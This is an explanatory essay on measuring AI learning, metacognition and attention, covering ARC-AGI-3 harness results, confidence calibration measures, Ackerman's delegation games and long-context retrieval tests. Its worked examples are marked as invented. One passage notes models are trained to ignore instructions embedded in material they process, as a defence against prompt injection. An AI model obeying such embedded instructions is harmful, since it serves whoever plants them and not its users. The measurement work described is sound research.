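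Astra is much better than its predecessor at learning through notes. ARC Prize describes how Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. One line recorded the turn number, the player's position, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Other notes listed rules or the next several moves in order. But the notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning they replaced. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter at all six reasoning settings, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning turned off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points.

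In the standard results, Astra unexpectedly scored higher with reasoning turned off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons a little does some of that thinking in private and then loses it.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For that comparison, Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like many other reports, compared it with Astra's 99.9% instead. As a measure of learning, though, the adapter seems closer to how people took the test, because people can remember what they were thinking one move ago without relying on notes. The standard harness therefore tests learning together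 with the ability to decide what to write down. With the adapter, however, outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning to see what the model has learned.

Astra, with the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still separate AI systems from people even after the systems could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra has passed the human baseline on this measure, but the games are small and predictable and always have a definite goal. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

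Part of the rise may come from prior knowledge. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and the model would then need fewer actions to learn each new one. The foundation tries to exclude systems trained this way, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The differences between the public and private games make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

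Harnesses can also contain their designers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, and the foundation then tested it on others with Claude Opus 4.6. The harness raised the score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0.0% in another game. This is why the official leaderboard excludes harnesses made for the benchmark. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its product, but the foundation warns against treating self-reported harness scores as progress toward AGI.

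At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes still reported the same two results for Astra. Anthropic and Google have released newer models, but the scores in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* are for coding, business workflows, science and robot control. These scores are weak evidence of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game.

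Contest entries have taken other approaches. The winner of a 2025 preview contest used reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far more than the leading chatbots scored on the full benchmark the following March, though the games were different. The foundation describes this method as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. In the 2026 contest, ARC Prize gave its first milestone prizes to three teams. One team added components to a standard template for an open model, but got its best score with all of them turned off. The team also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

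### Adding a delayed test

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a few minutes, as people who completed a game typically took about eight minutes. Each game is also separate, so a system that forgot everything between games could still score 100%. A fuller test would use equally unfamiliar material but return to it later.

Suppose a program generates an imaginary greenhouse with four benches and, for each run, a new hidden rule for where each plant goes. For instance, plants with spotted leaves might go on bench 4 if the pot is square and on bench 2 otherwise. The tester gives the system a pretest of 20 plants without feedback. A system that has no information about the rule should get about 25%.

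The system then sees examples in groups of ten, with unrelated work, such as summarizing letters, between groups. For each example, it chooses a bench, and the tester then tells it the right one. After each group, it takes a quiz on 20 new plants, again without feedback. Here are invented results for two systems.

| Examples seen | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
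| System A | 25% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| System B | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

Both systems finish at 95%, so the final quiz doesn't distinguish them. Psychologists often use trials to criterion, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a fixed standard. If the standard is at least 90% on two quizzes in a row, A needs 40 examples and B needs 70. Requiring two quizzes makes it less likely that a system passes by luck. A system whose true accuracy is 80% has about a 21% chance of getting 18 or more out of 20 on one quiz, but only about a 4% chance of doing so on two particular quizzes in a row.

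The measured difference in speed depends on the standard chosen. If a single quiz at 60% were enough, A would need 10 examples and B 40, so A would look four times as fast instead of less than twice as fast. Averaging the scores along the learning curve avoids this choice. Over the eight quizzes after the pretest, A averages 89% and B 67%. Publishing the whole curve is best, because a system that improves steadily and one that learns the rule suddenly can have the same average.

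A transfer test then checks whether the systems have learned the rule or only something that works for plants like those in the examples. It might describe the plants in a table instead of sentences and use new combinations of leaves, pots and flowers. A might get 90% and B 70%.

Finally, the tester clears the context, gives the systems a day's worth of other work, and tests them on new plants in a fresh session. Say A now gets 35% and B gets 85%. Retention is the share of the original gain that remains:

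retention = (delayed score − pretest score) ÷ (final score − pretest score)

For A this is (35 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or about 14%. For B it is (85 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25), or about 86%. Dividing A's delayed score by its final score would give 37%. This overstates retention, because a system that had forgotten everything would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of 26%.

A is therefore the better learner and B has the better memory, but a single score for both abilities would hide this difference. A would suit a job in which every task is new and short, while B would be more useful in a job that required applying the same rules for months.

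The tester should repeat the delayed test with any notes the system saved. If A reads its notes and scores 95%, it has kept the rule in a form it can use, and its 14% measures what it retains without them. As another control, the tester can state the rule at the start. If B still gets only 95%, its remaining mistakes are probably in applying the rule rather than learning it. A single rule may suit one system better than another, so the tester should run many rules and report how much the results vary.

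A system can score low on the delayed quiz and still retain some of what it learned. To check, the tester can teach A the same rule again and count how many examples it needs. If A needs 40 again, it has probably lost what it learned. If it needs only 15, while a new rule of similar difficulty still takes it 40, it has kept something that the quiz didn't detect.

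## Testing metacognition

In the greenhouse test, a system that could tell which plants it was still placing badly could ask for more examples of those and skip the rest. This would require metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues divide into knowledge, monitoring and control.

Suppose an assistant transcribes handwritten parish registers from the 1840s. Its metacognitive knowledge might include knowing that it often misreads old handwriting. Monitoring would be noticing that a surname could be either Harris or Norris, and control would be comparing the name with the family's other entries or asking someone to check. Any of these can fail without the others. The assistant could know that it makes many mistakes but be unable to tell which names are wrong, or it could doubt exactly the names it got wrong and still send off the page without checking them.

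| Part | What it includes | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | knowing one's limits, habits, ways of learning and stored information | ask the system to predict its scores on ten kinds of task, then give it the tasks |
| Monitoring | judging confidence, judging progress in learning, noticing errors, judging where information came from | after it reads a report, ask whether each fact came from the report or from earlier training |
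| Control | correcting errors, choosing how to learn | let it choose its next examples, and compare its progress with that of a system that gets random ones |

Metacognitive knowledge is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, and Burnell and colleagues concede that the first could be a special case of the second. For example, a model's training data may include the claim that language models miscount letters. The model could then report this weakness without examining itself, and the report might be wrong if its developer had since fixed the problem.

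Confidence is easier to test than other parts of metacognition because it can be compared with whether each answer is right. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) presents five measures of how well models' confidence matches their correctness, and describes them as calibration probes, "not a validated metacognition scale".

### Scoring confidence

A system's confidence can be good in two ways, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls calibration and sensitivity. A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is sensitive if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

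Three common scores treat these differently. In the formulas, *N* is the number of answers, *p* is the confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1), and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Brier score = the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all *N* answers

Expected calibration error (ECE) = the sum, over groups of answers with similar confidence, of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|, where *n* is the number of answers in the group

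AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half

Lower Brier scores and ECEs are better. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a graph that plots the share of right answers above each confidence level against the share of wrong answers above that level. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all.

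Here are invented results for three systems that each answered ten questions and got seven right.

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Brier | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% for all | 70% for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| System B | 90% for five, 60% for two | 90% for one, 60% for two | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| System C | 90% for all | 60% for all | 0.115 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

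System A is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. But its confidence doesn't help find the three mistakes, so someone with time to check only three answers would have to choose them at random. System C has the worst calibration, since it assigns 60% confidence to answers that are all wrong. Yet its confidence is the most useful of the three, because a user who knew its record could distrust every answer below 90%, and no such rule would work for A.

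System B is in between. There are 21 ways to pair one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones. Confidence is higher for the right answer in 10 pairs, equal in 9, and higher for the wrong answer in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (10 + 4.5) ÷ 21, or 0.69.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and sensitivity, which is why C does better than A on it. The ECE depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all ten of C's answers went into one group, their average confidence would be 81% and the ECE would fall from 0.25 to 0.11.

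A tester can get these confidence values by asking the model or by reading them from its output probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, so in a multiple-choice test the tester can look up the probability it gave "B". The two methods can give different values. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models mostly overstate their confidence when asked. It also reports that GPT-4's answer probabilities became less well calibrated after training with human feedback, possibly because the reward models tend to favour confident responses. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the findings on calibration as mixed and dependent on the task.

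### Why accuracy distorts the scores

A more accurate system can get better confidence scores without being any better at recognizing its own mistakes. For example, a system that gets 95% of its answers right and always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.0475, compared with 0.21 for System A, although neither can tell which of its answers are wrong.

With AUC the reason is less obvious. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, explain it using signal detection theory. Suppose a system has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. The theory treats each review as producing some amount of evidence on a single scale. Positive reviews produce more on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the system calls a review positive if the evidence is above some cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations,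 is the system's sensitivity, *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive reviews the system labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews it labels positive. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, *d*′ is about 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence is from the cut-off. On a hard task, the evidence from most reviews falls near the cut-off. Many right answers are then lucky guesses based on evidence as weak as that behind many wrong answers, so confidence is less useful for telling them apart. An unbiased ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1 gets 69% of the reviews right and has an AUC of about 0.66. With a *d*′ of 3, it gets 93% right and has an AUC of about 0.90. Both use all the evidence they have, so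 the second observer's higher AUC doesn't reflect better metacognition.

Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-*d*′. They take the confidence ratings and calculate what *d*′ an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. Dividing by the system's actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-*d*′ ÷ *d*′

If a system's *d*′ is 2 but its confidence ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a *d*′ of 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the system gets more information between answering and rating, as a model might if it kept reasoning.

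The M-ratio is better than a plain AUC for comparing systems of different accuracy, but psychologists designed it for tasks with two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean also note that recent work disputes whether it is fully independent of accuracy. The usual version assumes that the evidence varies equally for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a model without that assumption.

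### M-ratios of language models

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. After each answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

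The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so the ratings contained a lot of information about which answers were right, but always less than the models' own answers showed was available. Neither GPT-5's M-ratio nor that of DeepSeek's model differed significantly between tasks. Their AUCs did differ, and across the nine combinations of model and task, AUC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d*′. In one comparison, Mistral's model had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC when judging speech and writing than DeepSeek's model had when judging sentiment.

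These M-ratios depend partly on how the testers asked for confidence. Outside the sentiment task, the models didn't use the full five-point scale, and in one case Mistral's model used little more than two points. Servajean and Servajean also cite evidence that a scale from 0 to 20 can give a different efficiency from a scale from 0 to 10, and *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses meta-*d*′ to compare scales. Testers should therefore use the same scale for every system and for the people in the baseline.

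Better sensitivity makes it more useful for a model to leave out the answers it is least sure of. If the three invented systems had to answer only the five questions they were surest of, C would get all five right, while A would have to choose at random and could expect to get 70% right. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. When models answered only half of the questions, those with more informative confidence gained more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But their final accuracy depended mainly on their initial accuracy, so a weak model with excellent self-monitoring can still be less accurate than a strong one with none.

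### Is the confidence only a learned phrase?

People often write "I'm fairly sure" and "I could be wrong" online, and language models learn to produce these phrases. *Metacognition in LLMs* describes the view that apparent metacognition in these models is a by-product of copying complex patterns from their training data. If so, an output of "80%" confidence may be a typical reply to a question about confidence, produced without any check.

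In its simplest form, this objection implies that stated confidence is unrelated to correctness. The M-ratios contradict that, since meaningless numbers would give a ratio of about 0. But a model could predict its mistakes from the wording of the question. It might report high confidence for short questions about capital cities and low confidence for long ones about quantum chemistry. Its AUC would be well above 0.5, yet anyone who read the questions could make the same predictions.

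One way to test whether a model's confidence draws on private information about itself is to ask a second model to predict the first model's mistakes from the questions alone. If the second model's predictions are as accurate as the first model's confidence, that confidence is no evidence of private information. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, mentions two other teams that define introspection similarly, by comparing what only the model could know with what an outsider could know.

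Servajean and Servajean argue that users need the confidence ratings to predict the errors, and make no claim about whether the models really monitor themselves. DeepMind's taxonomy takes the same approach. But the mechanism still matters when conditions change. A model that bases its confidence on how hard a question looks will be confident about a hard question that looks easy, which is when a warning would be most useful.

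### Delegating a question

Animals can't say how sure they are, so researchers let them skip trials and see whether they skip the ones they would probably get wrong. Ackerman adapted this idea for language models in his Delegate Game.

A model first takes a baseline test, then plays a game with a teammate. Its prompt includes a record of how well the teammate did on earlier questions. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. The model never has to say how confident it is, so a stock phrase about being unsure doesn't help. It does well only if it passes its teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

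The potential gain is large. Suppose a model and its teammate would each get 60 out of 100 questions right alone. If the model gave its teammate exactly the 40 it would have missed, and the teammate got 60% of those right, the team would score 84.

Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on two sets of questions, one about science and one about obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. He measured how closely the models' decisions to delegate followed their baseline results after removing the effect of visible cues, such as a question's topic and length. For some models, the cues also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

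Many of the models showed a significant but weak relation. The strongest correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. One reason is that a model's answers can change between tests. When models chose to answer a question, their answers differed from the baseline nearly 30% of the time. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the options in the baseline test, which is a more direct sign of uncertainty. The best model's correlation on this measure was almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

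The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than the better member alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

A low score in this game doesn't always mean poor self-monitoring. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant, and Ackerman thinks this may explain why GPT-5, which he tested without extended reasoning, did poorly. Its reluctance is a propensity that could hide an ability to tell which questions are hard. A tester can reduce this problem by looking at which questions a model delegates rather than how many, but this doesn't work for a model that never delegates.

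### Predicting one's own answer

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answers, not just judge how sure it is of them. The model sees a question from the baseline test and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the answer, it has to work out what it would have said and then choose something else.

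Some answers would change anyway, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, telling the model its response had been lost and asking it to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, the difference is 30 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.375.

Many models changed their answers more often in the game, but at best about half as often as they should have. They might also have done so without predicting their own answers, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or somehow making their choices less consistent. Ackerman checked for these possibilities by looking at how often the new answer was right, whether it was the model's second choice in the baseline test, and whether the model's probabilities had become more spread out. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice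 questions.

These three were not the strongest models in the study, and models that did well in the Second Chance Game often did not do well in the Delegate Game. For language models, knowing how likely they are to be right may therefore be a separate ability from knowing what they would answer. People have a similar experience when a word is on the tip of their tongue and they are sure they know it but can't say it.

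Neither game rewards a model for sounding unsure, so the games are fairly good evidence against the objection about learned phrases. They are weaker evidence against the use of surface cues, because Ackerman could remove only the cues he measured. He also accepts that a developer might have trained a model to know which types of question it is bad at. He notes that Jack Lindsey's 2025 work at Anthropic on introspection used different methods and is consistent with his finding that the abilities are limited and depend on context.

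### Wagers

Delegation shows which questions a model doubts, but a wager can also show how much it doubts them. zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* suggests letting a model choose whether to answer or abstain, with money at stake. The idea comes from economics, where researchers often trust what people buy more than what they say they want. zxsimon and a partner entered the Kaggle contest's metacognition and executive functions categories, and won a prize in the latter.

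Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining earns nothing. If a model's confidence in its answer is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). This threshold is 67% when the penalty is 2 points and 80% when it is 4. If a model answers a question when the penalty is 2 but abstains when it is 4, its implied confidence is between 67% and 80%.

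This calculation assumes that the model is risk-neutral, meaning that it chooses the option with the highest expected score. A risk-averse model would abstain too often and appear less confident than it is. A tester could check for this by offering the same stakes on the draw of a coloured ball, with the odds stated in the prompt. If the model also refuses good bets on the ball, the tester can adjust the model's threshold.

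In a similar test without points, Servajean and Servajean's second experiment told the models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if it was wrong. The models usually became more reluctant to give that answer, and GPT-5 did so in every task. On a scale where 0 means no bias, GPT-5's cut-off under a stated risk was always more than 0.6 from 0, on the cautious side. With a *d*′ of 2, a shift from 0 to 0.6 would reduce the hit rate from 84% to about 66% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to about 5%.

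A model could also become cautious without using its uncertainty, by switching some of its risky answers at random, but that would lower its *d*′. In the example, switching 22% of the "positive" answers at random would also bring the hit rate down to 66%, but the false-alarm rate would fall only to 12%, so *d*′ would drop from 2 to about 1.55. In the experiment, *d*′ changed significantly in only 4 of 27 comparisons. This suggests that the models mostly changed the answers they had the weakest evidence for, as a system with metacognitive control would.

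### Knowing and acting

A model that adjusts to a risk when the prompt describes it may not do so unprompted. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that models give in ordinary question-and-answer tests with their behavior in interactive settings, and found that the two don't align. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will stop and ask when it should.

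GAUGE, the benchmark that won a grand prize in the Kaggle contest, measures this gap. According to Eros Innovation, it has three stages over several turns of conversation, with questions on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measures how accurate a model's confidence is, whether the model behaves differently when it is unsure, and whether its confidence and decisions are connected. The researchers ran it on eight models from four families. The company's press release doesn't describe each stage or give any scores, so it doesn't show how large a gap they found.

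An invented example shows why a test would need all three measurements. Three systems answer the same 100 questions and state the same confidence. They say 90% for 60 of the questions, and 54 of those answers are right. They say 50% for the other 40, and 20 of those are right. Each system then chooses which answers to submit, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 2 for each wrong one.

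| | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| System D | submits every answer | 22 |
| System E | withholds the 40 answers it is unsure of | 42 |
| System F | withholds 40 answers at random | about 13 |

E and F both have perfectly calibrated confidence and abstain equally often, so neither a calibration test nor a count of abstentions would distinguish them. A tester can find the difference only by checking which answers each system withholds. F does worse than D, which never abstains.

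Some tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* describes a benchmark of the same name, which tests whether models decline unanswerable or underspecified questions from 20 datasets. "How long is the flight to Paris?" is underspecified because it doesn't say where the flight starts. The scores include precision, the share of a model's refusals that are justified, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions that it refuses. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model refuses 30, 24 of them unanswerable, its precision is 80%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 0.69. A model that refused everything would have a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 0.57.

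Such a benchmark helps show whether a model will invent answers, but it tests metacognition less directly than delegation does. Nobody can answer the flight question, so a model can recognize the problem by reading carefully, but it has to judge its own knowledge to decide whether to answer a question about an obscure Danish painter.

Few of these results cover the newest models. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the contest's metacognition category, tested seven models on 100 items each in three runs. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.58) and GPT-5.4 (0.53), had the highest overall scores, and Gemma-3-27B, a small open model, had the lowest (0.30). This ranking is consistent with Ackerman's finding that newer models do better. However, newer models are usually more accurate too, so the ranking is weak evidence of better metacognition unless the scores are corrected for accuracy.

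## Testing attention

A failure of attention can make a system confidently wrong, as when it overlooks the one line in a contract that moves a deadline. Burnell and colleagues describe attention as a balance between two risks. A system that focuses too narrowly misses unexpected changes, while one that responds to everything around it loses track of its goal.

### The ability and the mechanism

"Attention" is also the name of an operation inside transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. When a transformer processes a token, it compares a list of numbers for that token, called a query, with a list for each token it can access, called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its token gets. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to mix information from the tokens.

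This operation lets a model favour relevant tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do so. A word that only looks relevant can match the query well. Relevant tokens also have to compete with everything else in the text. If one relevant token has a match score of *s* and *n* other tokens have a score of 0, then:

weight on the relevant token = *e*<sup>*s*</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*s*</sup> + *n*)

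With *s* = 5, the relevant token gets about 13% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 0.5% among 32,000. To keep its 13%, its score would have to rise to about 8.5. Tokens that score almost as high as the relevant one reduce its share more than ordinary filler does. If 100 of the original 1,000 tokens had a score of 4.5 instead of 0, the relevant token's share would fall from 13% to 1.5%.

A real model performs this operation many times in every layer and can learn sharper scores, so the formula can't predict how well it will do. Testers have to measure the ability from the model's behaviour.

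### Human tests and fair versions of them

Burnell and colleagues distinguish three abilities within selective attention: sustaining focus, ignoring distractions and shifting focus. They don't prescribe tests for these abilities, for attentional capacity or for stimulus-driven attention (noticing unexpected changes), but psychology has a classic test of each.

| Ability | Classic human test | Possible version for an AI system |
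|---|---|---|
| Capacity | follow four of eight identical dots as they all move around a screen | the same task on video, with more dots to follow each time |
| Sustaining focus | watch a pointer that moves in equal steps and report the rare double step | read sensor readings one message at a time and flag rare faults |
| Ignoring distractions | repeat what a voice says in one ear while another voice speaks in the other | answer questions about one of two conversations mixed together in a transcript |
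| Shifting focus | respond to a target that usually appears where an arrow points, but sometimes elsewhere | record one customer's orders from a group chat, then switch to another customer's on a signal |
| Stimulus-driven attention | count basketball passes in a film in which someone in a gorilla suit walks through | check invoices in a mailbox where a new message reports a gas leak |

The dot test is unfair to a system that receives only one video frame per second, because the dots are identical and nobody could track them across such widely spaced frames. A tester can check whether the task is possible by showing people the same frames. The tester can also ask the system to follow a single dot. If it loses even that one, the problem is probably perception.

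In the arrow test, people respond more slowly when the arrow misleads them. Speed is a poor measure for an AI system, so it is better to count its mistakes just after the switch and subtract the usual number. The system's task for each order should stay the same, because changing it would also test task switching, an executive function.

About half the viewers in the original experiment didn't notice the gorilla in the film. The experimenters could ask them about it afterwards because they couldn't watch the film again. A language model asked whether anything unusual happened can go back through the mailbox and find the message about the gas leak, so a better measure is whether it mentions the leak unprompted. But a model might notice the leak and still not mention it, because its developer may have trained it not to act on requests in the material it processes, as a defence against malicious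 instructions. The tester could therefore tell the model at the start to report anything urgent, without saying what that might be.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

The needle in a haystack is the best-known test of whether a language model can find what matters in a long text. Testers insert a sentence (the needle) into a long document and ask the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the surrounding text, and that such an artificial task is a poor guide to real ones. It proposes a test called NoCha, in which people who have read a book write pairs of closely matched claims about it. NoCha is more realistic, but a model could fail it by misunderstanding the plot as well as by overlooking a passage.

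Another weakness is that the question can share words with the needle. If the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?", a word processor's search function could find the needle. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) argues that many long-text benchmarks have such matches, including ones that use realistic documents.

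In NoLiMa, a model reads a long text made of randomly mixed pieces of books and has to say which character has been to Dresden. The clue is a sentence saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about Saxony, the state that contains Dresden. Each model first answers questions on short texts, which shows whether it has the necessary knowledge.

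In texts of 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half what they had scored in short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87.6% to 29.8%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better, falling from 97.0% to 79.8%. All of these models could accept inputs at least four times as long.

Modarressi and colleagues then looked for the cause. When the question named the opera house directly, accuracy stayed high even in long texts, so the models could still find a needle that shared words with the question. In another experiment, they kept the needle at the same distance from the end and lengthened the text before it. Scores on the harder questions still fell, so distance from the question can't fully explain the drop.

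One version of the test added a misleading sentence that mentioned Dresden but didn't say who had been there. A model's effective length here is the longest text in which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. The misleading sentence reduced GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000.

### Results from 2026

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small open models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task.

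| Length in tokens | Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B, conventional | Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 36.7% | 86.4% | 30.6% | 85.2% |
| 8,000 | 32.9% | 82.4% | 19.4% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 27.2% | 80.8% | 10.3% | 77.0% |
| 32,000 | 17.2% | 77.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |

When the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 53% on NoLiMa but only 11% on the conventional task. Qwen3-4B's scores fell by 87% and 12%, respectively. A tester who used only the conventional task would conclude that both models handle long texts fairly well. The low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens may partly reflect missing knowledge, since small models store fewer facts about opera houses.

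The paper mainly presents a way to adjust how a model encodes the positions of tokens, depending on the question. The adjustment raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model therefore already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it had missed. By contrast, LLMLingua-2 lowered the score at every length. It shortens prompts by deleting words that seem unimportant, which can delete the needle.

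Distractors do more harm when they resemble the passage needed to answer the question. *UNREAL* (2026) kept that passage in the input and added either random passages or search results for the question. The search results lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap grew with the number of passages added.

Even with good controls, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model missed the needle or misused it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must also cite the sentences they relied on, in texts of up to a million characters. A model that cites the sentence about Yuki but names someone else has found the evidence but failed at a later step. Some versions add a second sentence that either agrees or conflicts with common knowledge. The paper attributes most of the difficulty to retrieval.

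None of this is good evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Small models tend to be worse at these tasks, and the large models in NoLiMa's results are more than a year old. The general pattern may well hold for newer systems, but they probably start to fail at a different input length.

### Separating interference from length

Suppose a ferry company's log says that the *Aurora* will use berth 6 this week, and a passenger asks where to board it. A tester makes three versions of the log, each with 160 added notes. In the neutral version, the added notes are about the café menu and staff parking. In the similar version, they give the berths of other ferries. The mixed version has 40 similar notes and 120 neutral ones. All the notes are the same length, and the note about the *Aurora* stays in the same place. Here are invented results for two systems.

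| | No added notes | 160 neutral | 40 similar, 120 neutral | 160 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96% | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| System B | 96% | 80% | 79% | 76% |

As in the parcel test, the loss from distraction, or interference cost, is accuracy with neutral notes minus accuracy with similar ones. The loss from added length is accuracy with no added notes minus accuracy with neutral ones.

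When all the added notes are similar, A loses 2 points to length and 16 to interference, while B loses 16 to length and 4 to interference. Their scores in the last column are almost the same, but A has trouble ignoring other ferries and B has trouble with long logs of any kind. Filtering out notes about other ferries would help A a great deal, but B needs a shorter log.

With 400 questions in each condition, A's drop from interference has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 21 points. B's runs from about −2 to 10, so similar notes may do B no extra harm.

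The tester could make the distractors even more similar by adding notes on the *Aurora*'s berths in earlier weeks. Those notes belong in a separate condition, because the system would have to compare dates and some of its mistakes would then be failures of reasoning.

### Attention over time

Now suppose that the same systems monitor the port's fuel pumps. Each receives 1,200 readings, one message at a time, in four blocks of 300. Every block has 30 faults, which the system should flag. The tester repeats the exercise many times with new readings and gets these invented averages:

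| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults flagged, both systems | 93% | 85% | 77% | 69% |
| False alarms, System A | 7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, System B | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| *d*′, System A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| *d*′, System B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Psychologists call such a fall in detection a vigilance decrement. Both systems fell by 24 points, or 8 points from each block to the next. But *d*′, the measure of sensitivity used in the tests of confidence, shows that only B got worse at telling faults from normal readings. A still distinguishes them as well as it did at the start, but now needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. Telling A that a missed fault is worse than a false alarm might restore its performance. The same instruction would make B catch more faults but also raise more false alarms.

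In people, the decline is often attributed to fatigue or boredom. A language model has no obvious equivalent of fatigue, but its context fills up with old readings. To test whether this causes the decline, the tester can clear the context before the fourth block and repeat only the instructions. If B then flags 93% of the faults again, the accumulated text probably caused the decline. A product that clears or shortens its context automatically might show no decline at all, and by Burnell and colleagues' standard it would earn the higher score.

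### Does a machine have anything to allocate?

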